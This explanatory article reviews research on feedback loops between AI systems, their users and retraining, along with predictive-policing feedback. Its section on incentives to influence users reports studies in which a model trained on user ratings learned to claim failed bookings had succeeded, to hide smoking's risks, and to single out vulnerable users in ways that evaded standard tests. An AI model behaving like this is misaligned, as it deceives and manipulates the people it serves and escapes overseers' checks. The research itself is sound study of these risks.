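Hardt finds the same pattern when a developer trains each version of a language model on a mixture of real text and text from the previous version. If 20% of the text is real, the difference between the model and the real text shrinks by a fifth each round. Without real text, the model does not change. Keeping old generated text in the training set makes the correction much slower. Suppose a developer starts with one batch of text and adds an equally large batch each round, of which 20% is real. After ten rounds, 66% of the original error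 remains, compared with 11% if the developer uses only the latest batch. Removing 90% of the error while keeping all the old text would take more than 100,000 rounds.

### When users amplify what the assistant said

Users may state a claim more strongly than the assistant did. If the assistant writes that landlords "usually have about 30 days," a user may tell a forum that the legal limit is 30 days. The influence *b* can then exceed 1, in which case retraining without a penalty makes the error grow.

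Let *f* be a score that is positive if the assistant leans toward 14 days, negative if it leans toward 30, and 0 if it favors neither. Suppose the assistant starts at −1, the independent signal is only 0.1 in favor of 14 days, and *b* is 1.5. Without a penalty, the score goes from −1 to −1.4 to −2 and keeps falling. With a penalty of *d* = 1, it goes from −1 to −0.7 to −0.48, becomes positive in the seventh round, and settles at 0.2. The assistant ends up favoring the right answer, even though its own influence was much stronger than the independent signal.

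The penalty recovers the direction of the signal but not its size, so the score can be used to tell which answer has more independent support, but not how confident the assistant should be. With *d* = 2, the same assistant would settle at about 0.07 instead of 0.2, even though users know just as much about the law in both cases.

The penalty pulls scores toward zero, so zero also has to be neutral. In the earlier deposit example, zero meant always answering 30 days. With a penalty of 0.25 and 80% of users copying it, that assistant would give the right answer in only 44% of chats, even though the other 20% of users know the law.

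In Hardt's example, clicks on a website depend 90% on how the site ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. With retraining, the site eventually ranks items by quality. This works if the site's influence is equally strong for every item, because all the scores then change by the same factor and stay in the same order.

If the influence varies between claims, their scores can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one claim has an independent signal of 0.3 and an influence of 0.2, while another has a signal of 0.1 and an influence of 0.8. Without a penalty, the first settles at 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, and the second at 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. The second claim gets the higher score, although its independent support is only a third as strong. An assistant could make this mistake if people knew one subject from experience and learned about another mostly by asking the assistant.

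### What the independent signal contains

Retraining can remove the assistant's own influence from the result, but the independent users' beliefs that it recovers may be wrong. If only 40% of those users know the 14-day rule and the others remember 30 days from an old lease, the assistant ends up answering 14 days in 40% of its chats. If many people already believed that tenants from a certain neighborhood damage their apartments more often, retraining would preserve that prejudice in the same way.

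On some questions, users may have no source of information independent of the assistant. For example, a new tenant in a small town may only be able to learn how long local landlords take to return deposits by asking the assistant. More rounds of feedback from such tenants would not help correct its answers.

Even if some users are informed, their feedback may not reach the developer. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study a similar problem in lending, where a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them a loan. In their example, everyone would repay, but the lender accepts only the 10% of applicants with a certain trait. All the repayments it sees come from people with that trait, so retraining links the trait to repayment as strongly as the model allows, even though the model doesn't change how anyone behaves.

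For an assistant, *s* and *b* depend on whose feedback enters the training data. Suppose 20% of users know the deadline, but their conversations are half as likely as other users' to reach the developer, perhaps because many of them use business accounts. Informed users then provide 11% of the feedback, and removing 90% of the error takes 20 rounds instead of 11.

These calculations also assume unlimited feedback on every question. Hardt proves a similar result for a model that learns from one response at a time, as long as its adjustments get smaller and smaller. If they stay the same size, random variation between users can leave a lasting error.

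### Measuring the assistant's influence in two rounds

A developer who knew *b* wouldn't have to wait dozens of rounds. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining can reveal it. Subtracting the update rule for one round from the rule for the next removes *s* and leaves

*f*(*t* + 2) − *f*(*t* + 1) = [*b*/(1 + *d*)] × [*f*(*t* + 1) − *f*(*t*)]

Each change in the assistant's answer is therefore *b*/(1 + *d*) times the previous change. In the deposit example with *b* = 0.8 and no penalty, the share of correct answers rises from 0 to 0.20 to 0.36. The changes are 0.20 and 0.16, so *b* = 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. The first round gives *s* = 0.20, and retraining would eventually reach 0.20/(1 − 0.8) = 1. After two rounds, the developer could switch to answering "14 days" every time.

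The method fails if the assistant's answer doesn't change. If an assistant has said 30 days for years and still says it after retraining, its developer learns nothing about *b*. The answer could be stable because informed users agree with it or because everyone copies it.

Small measurement errors can also mislead the developer when the influence is strong. With *b* = 0.95, the share of correct answers rises from 0 to 5% and then to 9.75%. If the developer measures the last figure as 10.25%, half a percentage point too high, the estimate of *b* becomes 1.05, and a slow correction looks like a growing error.

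The method also assumes that *s* and *b* stay the same from one round to the next. Suppose 80% of users copy the assistant and 60% of the others know the law at first, but news coverage informs the rest before the second round. The share of correct answers goes from 0 to 12% to 29.6%. The developer would estimate *b* at 1.47 and calculate an impossible final share below zero, although the actual share is approaching 100%. Developers also change other training data and methods between versions, which could have a similar effect.

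A developer can instead give different answers to different groups and compare what the groups later say. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) use this approach in *Actions Have Consequences* to detect whether predictions affect outcomes, and find that it can miss an effect if there are too few trials. Ordinary chat logs may not contain the variation in answers that this comparison needs. According to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), if the input completely determines the prediction, past data can't separate the prediction's effect from the input's unless other conditions hold.

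If everyone who asks about deposits gets the same answer, the developer can't learn from the logs how those people would have responded to a different one. Assistants often vary their answers to the same question, which could help if the developer records who got which answer. Deliberately varying the answers is harder to justify, since it could mean giving some tenants a deadline that the developer believes is wrong.

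## When users and the assistant learn from each other

In the retraining calculations, users respond to the assistant's latest answer in the same way each time. Real users also grow more certain, acquire tastes and change their habits, and the assistant learns from them as they do. Several recent models include changes in both the users and the assistant. In some of these models, a false belief becomes permanent even though people keep seeing evidence against it, while in others the same kind of feedback loop only delays the correction.

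### How evidence gets counted again

Qiu and colleagues model one assistant and *N* − 1 users estimating an unknown number, such as the average number of days that landlords in a town take to return a deposit. In each round, they each make a noisy observation. Each holds a private belief, based only on their own observations, and an aggregate belief, which also includes what others have reported. Users see the assistant's aggregate belief, the assistant sees theirs, and users don't talk to each other.

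A belief consists of an estimate and a precision, which grows by one unit with each observation and measures how certain the belief is. In each round, every participant updates the precision of their aggregate belief by the rule

*new precision* = *private precision* + *trust* × *precision the others reported last round*

The new estimate is the average of the private and reported estimates, weighted in the same way. A trust weight of 0.1 means that ten reported observations count as much as one of your own. The rule suits independent sources, but these aren't independent, because the assistant's belief already includes what each user told it earlier.

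Suppose there are 100 users and all the trust weights are 0.1. One user's observation first adds 0.1 to the assistant's precision. Each of the 100 users then adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to their own precision when they update on the assistant's belief. When the assistant updates on theirs, it adds 100 × 0.01 × 0.1, which is 0.1 again. The assistant therefore counts the same observation again, with the same weight, every two rounds.

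In general, each trip around the loop multiplies an observation's weight by

(*N* − 1) × *assistant's trust in each user* × *users' trust in the assistant*

If this loop strength is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone's estimate converges to the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimates have no chance of converging to it. In the example with 100 users, the loop strength is exactly 1, so estimates still converge to the truth, but everyone becomes far too confident. Under the update rule, after 100 rounds the assistant would be as certain as if it had 27,550 independent observations, although the group had made only 10,100.

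If the trust weights rise to 0.2, the loop strength is 4. The oldest observations carry the most weight because they have passed through the loop the most times. However long the process runs, the first two rounds of observations keep about three-quarters of the total weight. If those observations happen to be too high, the shared estimate stays too high. When Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times with a loop strength of only 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

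The printed theorem refers to private beliefs, but this seems to be a notation error. A private estimate is an average of independent observations, so it approaches the truth whatever the assistant does. The proof in the appendix follows aggregate beliefs, which do lock in. Every user therefore still has the information needed to correct the error, but that information hardly affects what they report.

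With a million users, trust weights of only slightly more than 0.001 are enough for lock-in. However, a popular assistant may still not reach this threshold, because people usually trust each member of a group less as the group grows, as Qiu and colleagues point out. A poll of 5 million people may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends. If the assistant averages its users, giving each a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the number of users cancels out, and lock-in requires users to give the assistant's evidence more weight than their own. Qiu and colleagues don't estimate these weights for any real assistant, and their model leaves out fact-checking and anything the assistant learns from sources other than its users.

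### A simulated debate and a year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues tested whether language models that exchange opinions in words also converge. They had GPT-4.1 nano play 100 people, each with a short opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether US Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each of 200 rounds, the simulated people consulted an "authority", which was played by the same model and drew on the group's opinions. A stronger model then placed everyone's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. The group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four questions, including the Ginsburg question, where the average had started close to 0.5.

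The instructions encouraged this result by telling the simulated people that the authority had expertise and requiring them to take an unambiguous stance instead of calling the issue complex. The simulation shows that a shared adviser can bring a group to one extreme. It can't show that a false belief would survive evidence against it, because nobody received new evidence during the debate and the questions had no agreed right answer.

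Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Huang later used to measure pushback. Their version had 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They used language models to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree with related concepts close together. They counted a set of user messages as more diverse if two concepts picked from it at random tended to be farther apart in the tree. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics and religion.

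If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster after a version trained on more recent human data replaces an older one. The evidence for a general decline was mixed. Diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it fell for both when the analysis covered all concepts. Diversity also tended to rise with use among light users and fall among heavy ones.

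The evidence on new versions was stronger. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes in the data. But for the last change, other measures gave weak or no evidence of a downturn, and one suggested a rise.

A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for differences between them. All six measures fell after version changes, but only two declines were statistically significant. Those two were about 0.1 per version change, which is small if the scales are in standard deviations, as they appear to be. The decline on the main measure was similar in size but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

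Other explanations are possible. Users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, and GPT-4 data are missing for about four months. Something else may also have changed around the same dates, such as the new versions' abilities, which could have attracted different requests. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't mean that people's beliefs have changed. A tenant who spends a week asking only about a deposit dispute will have less diverse conversations without adopting anyone's view.

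### Preferences that follow the model

Wei and colleagues study preferences instead of estimates. In each round, a model produces several candidate outputs and users pick one, usually one that matches their current preferences. The developer retrains the model on the picked outputs, possibly mixed with reference data, which are real examples from outside the loop. Users' preferences then shift toward what the new model produces. The two rules are:

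- *new share of an output* = (1 − *η*) × *its share of the reference data* + *η* × *its share of users' picks*
- *new preferences* = (1 − *β*) × *old preferences* + *β* × *average features of the new model's outputs*

Here *η* is the fraction of the training data that users picked, and *β* is how quickly preferences adapt.

Without reference data (*η* = 1), any output can end up as the only one the model produces and the only one users want. This happens if the output starts far enough ahead in both the model and users' preferences.

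Repeatedly training an assistant on the drafts users pick can make a wrong figure dominate, even if users' preferences stay fixed. Suppose the assistant writes many drafts about the deposit, and users who wrongly expect 30 days are four times as likely to pick a given draft if it says 30 as if it says 14. If 10% of the drafts say 30 at first, 99% do after five rounds. If half of the training data is instead reference text that always says 14, the share of drafts that say 30 settles at a third. If at least three-quarters of the data is reference text, the wrong figure disappears.

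Wei and colleagues prove that when user preferences also change, enough reference data leads the model and its users to a single end state, wherever they began. They tested this with an image generator and simulated users. When the users preferred airplanes and the developer added no real images, airplanes rose from about 10% of the generated images to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the users preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real images, the ten kinds of image stayed about equally common in both cases.

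In these tests, preferences moved at most 1% of the way toward the model's output per round, or about 18% over the whole run. The takeover therefore came mostly from selection by users whose tastes the researchers had fixed at the start. Changing *β* changed how fast preferences moved, but the lock-in remained.

The proof also sets a much stricter condition than the experiment needed, because it has to cover the worst case. At the settings used, it guarantees a single end state only if users pick fewer than about one in ten billion training examples, whereas one in ten was low enough in the experiment.

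The content of the reference data matters as much as the amount. In another test, Wei and colleagues wanted each of four kinds of picture to make up at least 8% of the output. An even mix of real images failed for all four kinds when it supplied half of the training data, but a mix weighted toward those kinds succeeded while supplying only a third. A large general collection might do little to correct the assistant's answer about the deposit deadline if it contains almost no housing law, and it would help preserve the error if it includes forum posts that repeat the old answer.

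### When a user and a personal assistant fall behind together

The loop can also form between one person and one assistant. Suppose a tenant's assistant has learned that the tenant likes to send friendly letters. Companies then buy most of the apartments in town and respond only to formal notices. The tenant gradually learns this from unanswered letters, but the assistant keeps suggesting friendly ones.

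Tomašev and colleagues represent the user's values, the assistant's record of them, and the values that would best suit current conditions as points in a space. In each step, these rules apply:

- *new record* = (1 − *λ*) × *old record* + *λ* × *user's current values*
- *change in user's values* = *α* × (*record* − *user's values*) + *w* × (*best-suited values* − *user's values*), plus the influence of friends and some random exploration

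The assistant learns from the user at rate *λ* and pulls the user toward its record with strength *α*, while the user learns from experience at rate *w*. If conditions change at a constant speed *v*, the user eventually lags behind them by *v*(*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*). The gap between the user and the assistant is *v*/*λ*, which does not depend on *α*.

The next table applies these equations to the paper's default settings (*λ* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05, *v* = 0.002), leaving out friends and random exploration. The last column shows how long a user takes to adjust halfway after conditions change suddenly and then stay constant.

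| Assistant's pull (*α*) | Gap between user and assistant | Gap between user and conditions | Chance of using the assistant | Steps to make up half of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 99.8% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 99.8% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 99.8% | 80 |

This is how the trust trap arises. In the model, people decide whether to use the assistant based on how well it matches their own values. That match is equally close in all three rows, so users in the last row have no more reason to object than those in the first, even though they are six times as far behind. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape, because an assistant that hides its disagreements with users seems to match them even better. In the basic equations, though, using the assistant less would not weaken its pull, so the trap leaves users without a warning about the lag but doesn't cause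 it.

If conditions stop changing, the record catches up with the user, the pull disappears, and the user adapts fully. In this case, what Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in is a delay, though it can be long. In one simulation, a strongly pulled population remained poorly adapted throughout the 120 steps after a large shock.

If institutions follow people's values, the delay can also slow change in the conditions themselves. Suppose institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from conditions. If the assistant has no pull, the model's formula then gives conditions that change at half the speed outside forces alone would produce. If *α* is 0.5, they change at a seventh of that speed.

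All of this assumes that some set of values suits the conditions best. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claim here and that resisting a social change can be morally necessary. An assistant that is slow to adapt could then help its user.

### Whether a faster assistant helps

In that model, an assistant that updates its record faster reduces the user's lag. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a single AI system that learns from a whole population.

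In their model, each person starts with one noisy but unbiased piece of information and never receives another. People then repeatedly average the beliefs of those around them with the AI's output. The AI's own rule is

*new output* = *ρ* × *old output* + (1 − *ρ*) × *weighted average of people's current beliefs*

so a low *ρ* means fast updating. Everyone eventually agrees, and Acemoglu and colleagues compare the consensus with the plain average of all the original information.

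The population consists of a majority and a minority, and people in each mostly listen to their own group. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, its information deserves two-thirds of the weight. In a very segregated population, conversation alone gives it nearly 80%, because majority views get repeated more often before they reach anyone else. If both groups rely on the AI equally, training it with more than 80% of the weight on the majority always makes the consensus worse than having no AI.

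A developer could try to compensate by choosing other weights, but would not know exactly how segregated the population is or how much each group relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for weights that improve the consensus across a range of cases. A range of weights works if the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but practically none do if it updates faster, because it keeps learning from beliefs that repetition has already distorted.

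They also find that separate systems, each trained on the group that knows its topic, improve beliefs on every topic, while replacing them with one general system worsens beliefs on at least one. This result is partly due to the model's assumption that people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero instead of no belief. A system trained on everyone therefore treats those zeros as information.

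The two conclusions about speed differ because new information enters only one of the models. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, users keep learning from their surroundings, and a fast assistant picks up what they learn. In the other model, nobody learns anything from outside after the start, so a fast AI can only pick up what people have already told each other. That model can't show whether new evidence would correct a mistaken consensus.

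### Why some beliefs recover

| Model | New evidence after the start | Its weight | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, loop strength below 1 | Private observations | Similar to that of old evidence | Truth |
| Qiu and colleagues, loop strength above 1 | Private observations | Vanishes next to that of old evidence | Confident false belief |
| Wei and colleagues, no reference data | None | None | One output with a large early lead |
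| Wei and colleagues, enough reference data | Reference data in each round | Fixed share | One end state, whatever the start |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Users' experience | Fixed pull in each step | Recovery after a sudden change, lag during steady change |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | None | None | Consensus that reweights the original information |

The first two rows have the same supply of new evidence, so independent evidence isn't enough unless it also keeps its weight. When each round replaces a fixed fraction of the old belief, as in Wei and colleagues' model with reference data, old errors fade. This is also why a weak independent signal could prevail in Hardt's result. Qiu and colleagues' participants instead add up precision, so every repetition makes them more certain and new evidence counts for less. Adding up precision works better if the sources are independent, since their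 agreement should make people more confident. It fails here because the participants don't notice when their own evidence comes back to them.

People who did notice could do much better. In *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), people keep receiving private information about something that changes, and also see what their neighbors did earlier. The group learns well if people use Bayes' rule correctly and their neighbors have different enough kinds of information. This requires "anti-imitation", or giving some neighbors' views negative weight to cancel out information already counted through others.

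An assistant that reads ten forum posts saying "30 days" faces the same problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tested whether two small language models could learn to ignore reports that only repeat earlier ones. The models read a series of invented reports and estimated the probability that a statement was true. The text identified each report as either a new observation or a repeat of an earlier report, so a careful reader could always calculate the right answer.

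After ordinary training on correct probabilities, eight repeats of old evidence shifted the models' estimates by an average of 1.0 to 1.1 on the log-odds scale. A shift of 1 turns a probability of 50% into 73% or 27%. The models' estimates differed between a copied report and a new one by only 3% to 7% of the correct amount.

A second training method also rewarded the models for keeping their estimates steady when a report added nothing new. It cut the shift by about 90% and raised the other figure from 3–7% to 77–78%. The models still responded to new evidence. The comparison favors this method somewhat, because the ordinary training included no examples of repeated reports.

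In another simulation, simulated people repeated a model's output more often when the model was more confident, as they might with a persuasive assistant. The second method reduced the models' errors in this simulation by 65% to 91%, but the models always had a record of where each report came from. A tenant who writes "I thought it was 30 days" doesn't say where that number came from, and often couldn't say.

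### Drift and incentives to influence users

In these models, people's views shift as a side effect of users and the assistant learning from each other, and the assistant isn't rewarded for changing those views. A different problem arises when training scores an assistant on users' later reactions, because the assistant can then score higher by changing the users.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines when a training objective creates an incentive to influence a person. The incentive exists if every strategy that scores best on the objective makes the person's way of judging outcomes develop differently than it would if the AI did nothing.

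In the main example, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects at first, which loses the AI 100 points, but once converted he gives it 100 points each time it shows him more conspiracy content. If the AI is scored on Bob's reactions at each moment, converting him loses points when it plans only one step ahead, breaks even over two steps, and gains points over three or more.

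The deposit error could arise in either way, and the chats might look the same in both cases. An assistant might say 30 days because that figure was in its training data, and tenants would pick it up by accident. But suppose a developer scores the assistant on how satisfied tenants are after they move out. Tenants who expect to wait 30 days will be pleased when the money arrives on day 28. Training could then reinforce the wrong answer because that answer lowers tenants' expectations.

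Optimizing only for short-term results removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately, and only a system that optimizes over a longer period would account for the trust it loses. Scoring the AI by the person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the AI scores best by keeping him one. Asking him again later may not help, because he will probably say he wants to stay as he is. Similarly, someone with a copied expectation would confirm it if the developer asked.

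Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find a serious flaw in each. The most cautious rule lets the AI influence a person only if they would judge the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing, under every set of preferences they might come to have. This permits some useful influence, such as teaching, but often rules out everything the AI could do. In Bob's case, it would prevent the conversion, but it would also stop the AI from showing Bob conspiracy theories if he already wanted them.

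Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on feedback leads to manipulation in practice. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model almost always behaved acceptably at first, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

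In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. This exploits users' ignorance of the error more than it changes what they want. Another task came closer to Carroll and colleagues' concern. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and later rated the model more highly if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to try the harmful activity.

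Manipulation also appeared when only a few users rewarded it. In simulated therapy conversations, some users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and gave it good ratings when it encouraged their harmful plans. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage their plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. A developer who read a random sample of chats could easily miss this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect it.

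These results are hard to apply to real products because the users were simulated. Language models generated their reactions, and the researchers wrote the vulnerable users to be easy to exploit. Williams and colleagues call the smoking setup unrealistic. The experiments show what training can do if users give such ratings, but not how many real users do.

Later evidence from real ratings is less direct. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated risky conversations with Claude more favorably than average, and the update that made GPT-4o more flattering included a reward based on ratings. Neither case shows a model learning to pick out vulnerable users.

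Incentives may also be harder to remove than drift. In the drift models, independent evidence corrects the error if it keeps enough weight. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, but this reduced the harmful behavior only a little. Having another AI remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. But the model still got higher ratings by manipulating users, and in some tests it learned subtler ways to do so.

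## Feedback loops in predictive policing and recommendation

Nobody has measured how strongly a real assistant and its users influence each other over many rounds of training. Predictive policing and recommendation systems are older and have a longer record. The first forecast where crime will occur so that police can patrol there, and the second choose which videos or posts people see. Both learn from data that their own outputs helped produce.

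Police data come from crimes that officers discover on patrol and crimes that residents report. Reports are the counterpart of user pushback, because residents can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby. Policing is therefore a good case for studying how much an outside signal helps a system whose other data depend on its own predictions.

### How patrols produce their own evidence

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) studied drug crime in Oakland, California. Police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the rest of the city. But estimates from a national health survey suggested that people used drugs at similar rates everywhere. Lum and Isaac fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of policing software, and recorded where it would have sent patrols on each day of 2011.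 It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

They then simulated feedback by increasing recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and including the extra crimes in the next day's data. Over the year, the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places where it had already sent police.

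The study assumed the 20% figure rather than measuring it. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study ran PredPol's published algorithm and did not examine predictions the company had sold. Lum answered other objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Lum and Isaac studied drug crime, which PredPol does not forecast, because health surveys offer a comparison with police data. Their records included crime reports as well as arrests. The feedback result depends only on the assumption that police find more crime where they look for it, not on the drug-use estimates.

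*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of colored balls. One officer covers two areas. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its color shows where the crime happened. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area that matches its color. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same color goes into the urn.

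If crime is equally common in both areas, the urn does not reliably settle at an even split. The long-run split depends on the starting balls and on chance in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every long-run split is equally likely.

Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the officer visits both equally often, 52.4% of new records come from B, which matches its share of crime. But the officer then goes to B more often because of those records, and B's share of new records rises above 52.4%. The odds that a new record comes from B are always 1.1 times the odds that the officer goes there, so B's share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100%. That outcome is also performatively stable, since an officer who never visits A records nothing there.

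The proof describes a limit, and the urn may take an extremely long time to approach it. If the urn starts out even and keeps every ball, B's share on the average path reaches 90% only after the number of records has grown more than ten-billionfold. Discarding old records speeds this up, but if a record stays in the data for an average of one year, the shift to 90% still takes about 24 years.

Patrols concentrate in one area faster when the difference in crime is larger. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. The patrols converged on the area with more crime within 1,000 simulated days.

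### How much residents' reports help

Suppose residents of both areas also report crimes every day, at rates that match the true ones. Let *w* be the weight of reports in the data, which leaves 1 − *w* for crimes that officers discover. Let *p* and *q* be the crime rates in the busier and the quieter area. The busier area's patrol share *x* settles where it equals that area's share of new records:

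*x* = [(1 − *w*)*xp* + *wp*] / [(1 − *w*)(*xp* + (1 − *x*)*q*) + *w*(*p* + *q*)]

Only the terms with 1 − *w* depend on where the officer goes. Multiplying out gives the quadratic equation that Ensign and colleagues solve. The table shows the busier area's long-run share of patrols for several weights.

| Weight of reports | Oakland areas, 3.69 and 2.82 crimes a day | Areas with crime on 11% and 10% of visits |
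|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 54% |
| 1 (the correct share) | 56.7% | 52.4% |

Giving reports a weight of only 0.1 removes about half of the error in the Oakland case, and a weight of 0.5 leaves an error of about three percentage points. A small outside signal can therefore keep one area from receiving all the patrols, but the patrols reach the correct share only if discovered crimes have no weight.

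Hardt's retraining model with a penalty had a similar result. The data rank the two areas correctly but exaggerate the difference between them. A police chief could use the data to tell which area has more crime, but if she used them to divide 100 officers fairly, she would send 78 to the busier area instead of 57.

Ensign and colleagues add that the remaining error is small when crime rates are similar, which is also when a forecast is least useful. PredPol's algorithm did worse than the urn model in their simulations. Its forecasts varied widely from run to run, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included many reports.

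### Correcting for where the patrols went

Police know how often they sent patrols to each area, and Ensign and colleagues use this to correct the data. If patrols go to one area 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the correction randomly discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover in the first area and 10% of those they discover in the second.

Suppose the officer makes 1,000 visits and finds a crime on one in ten. The 900 visits to one area produce 90 records, and the correction keeps 9 of them. The 100 visits to the other area produce 10 records, and the correction keeps 9 of those too. The remaining records correctly show that the two areas are equally dangerous. If their crime rates differed, the remaining records would differ in the same proportion.

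A department can apply the same idea without discarding records by giving each one a weight that falls as the frequency of patrols rises, much as survey statisticians give less weight to people from groups they sampled heavily. Residents' reports don't need this weighting, because residents can file them whether or not an officer is nearby.

In the urn simulations, the corrected patrol shares converged to the true crime shares, with or without reports. With PredPol's algorithm, they kept fluctuating around the true shares.

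The method works best when it starts early. In the example, the correction keeps 18 of 100 discovered crimes. If 99% of patrols had gone to one area, it would keep only about two, so learning anything would take far longer. If police have stopped visiting an area, they discover no crimes there, and only reports can show what is happening.

### When some residents report less than others

The calculation so far assumed that reports match the true crime rates. But residents of the busier Oakland area could instead report half as large a share of crimes as residents of the quieter one. If reports have a weight of 0.5, the busier area would then get 44% of the patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. Relying on reports alone would lower its share to 40%. Giving an outside signal more weight helps only if the people who supply it are representative.

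Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, examined this problem with survey data from about 10,000 people in the 19 urban districts of Bogotá, Colombia. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who reported a crime ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. The researchers simulated six years of crime with these reporting rates, trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes only, and had it choose the 50 most dangerous square kilometers each day.

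Usaquén had the highest share of crime victims and the lowest reporting rate. The model predicted only about 20% of the actual number of hot spots there. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it predicted 26% too many. A place in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. The simulation included no feedback from patrols, so unequal reporting alone was enough to cause these errors.

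One remedy is to divide each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district much closer to the truth, but the model still often put them in the wrong places within a district, because the survey didn't show which streets the missing reports would have come from. Similarly, a developer who knew that tenants rarely object could give their objections more weight, but this wouldn't show which wrong answers tenants hadn't objected to.

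It is hard to guess which groups underreport crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research that found the highest reporting rates for assaults in which both the victim and the offender were Black. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites a study of crimes between 1973 and 2005 that found non-white victims were less likely to report them.

Policing can also change how much crime people report. Isaac describes a study of 26 large American cities in which 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% higher reporting rate for household thefts. Trust in the police can matter more than the number of officers. After police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, residents of minority neighborhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer 911 calls than expected. The reports were still independent of any forecast, but the beating had made them a worse measure of crime.

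### What happens in real cities

Real crime moves around, so the feedback loop is less regular than in an urn model. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with hot spot policing, an older approach that sends officers wherever past crimes cluster. The study replayed 300 days of Baltimore's crime records under eight settings. Residents reported 40% of crimes in half of the settings and none in the rest.

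PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also tended to treat Black and white neighborhoods more equally than hot spot policing, the older approach, did. But its patrols became less evenly distributed across neighborhoods over time in all eight settings. The same happened with hot spot policing in six settings when it used one month of records, and in three when it used a longer history. Replacing the forecasting software with a simpler method therefore wouldn't remove the loop.

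PredPol's patrols mostly drifted toward white neighborhoods when the data included all crimes, but drifted toward Black neighborhoods when the data included only aggravated assaults. Sometimes the inequality shrank temporarily. Semsar and colleagues suggest this can happen when reports begin to come from a new neighborhood, and that the inequality grows again once patrols have moved there. Their simulation used the same reporting rate for every neighborhood and left out any effect of patrols on crime.

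Two studies used real patrols. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analyzed a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. On each day of the trial, officers received a map with 20 small target areas, without knowing whether PredPol's method or a human analyst had chosen them. The forecasts used reported burglaries and car thefts, not arrests.

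The ethnic makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the target areas and days when analysts did. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but more crime happened in those areas too. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions, and in the third they were lower with the algorithm (8.5%) than with the analysts (14.9%).

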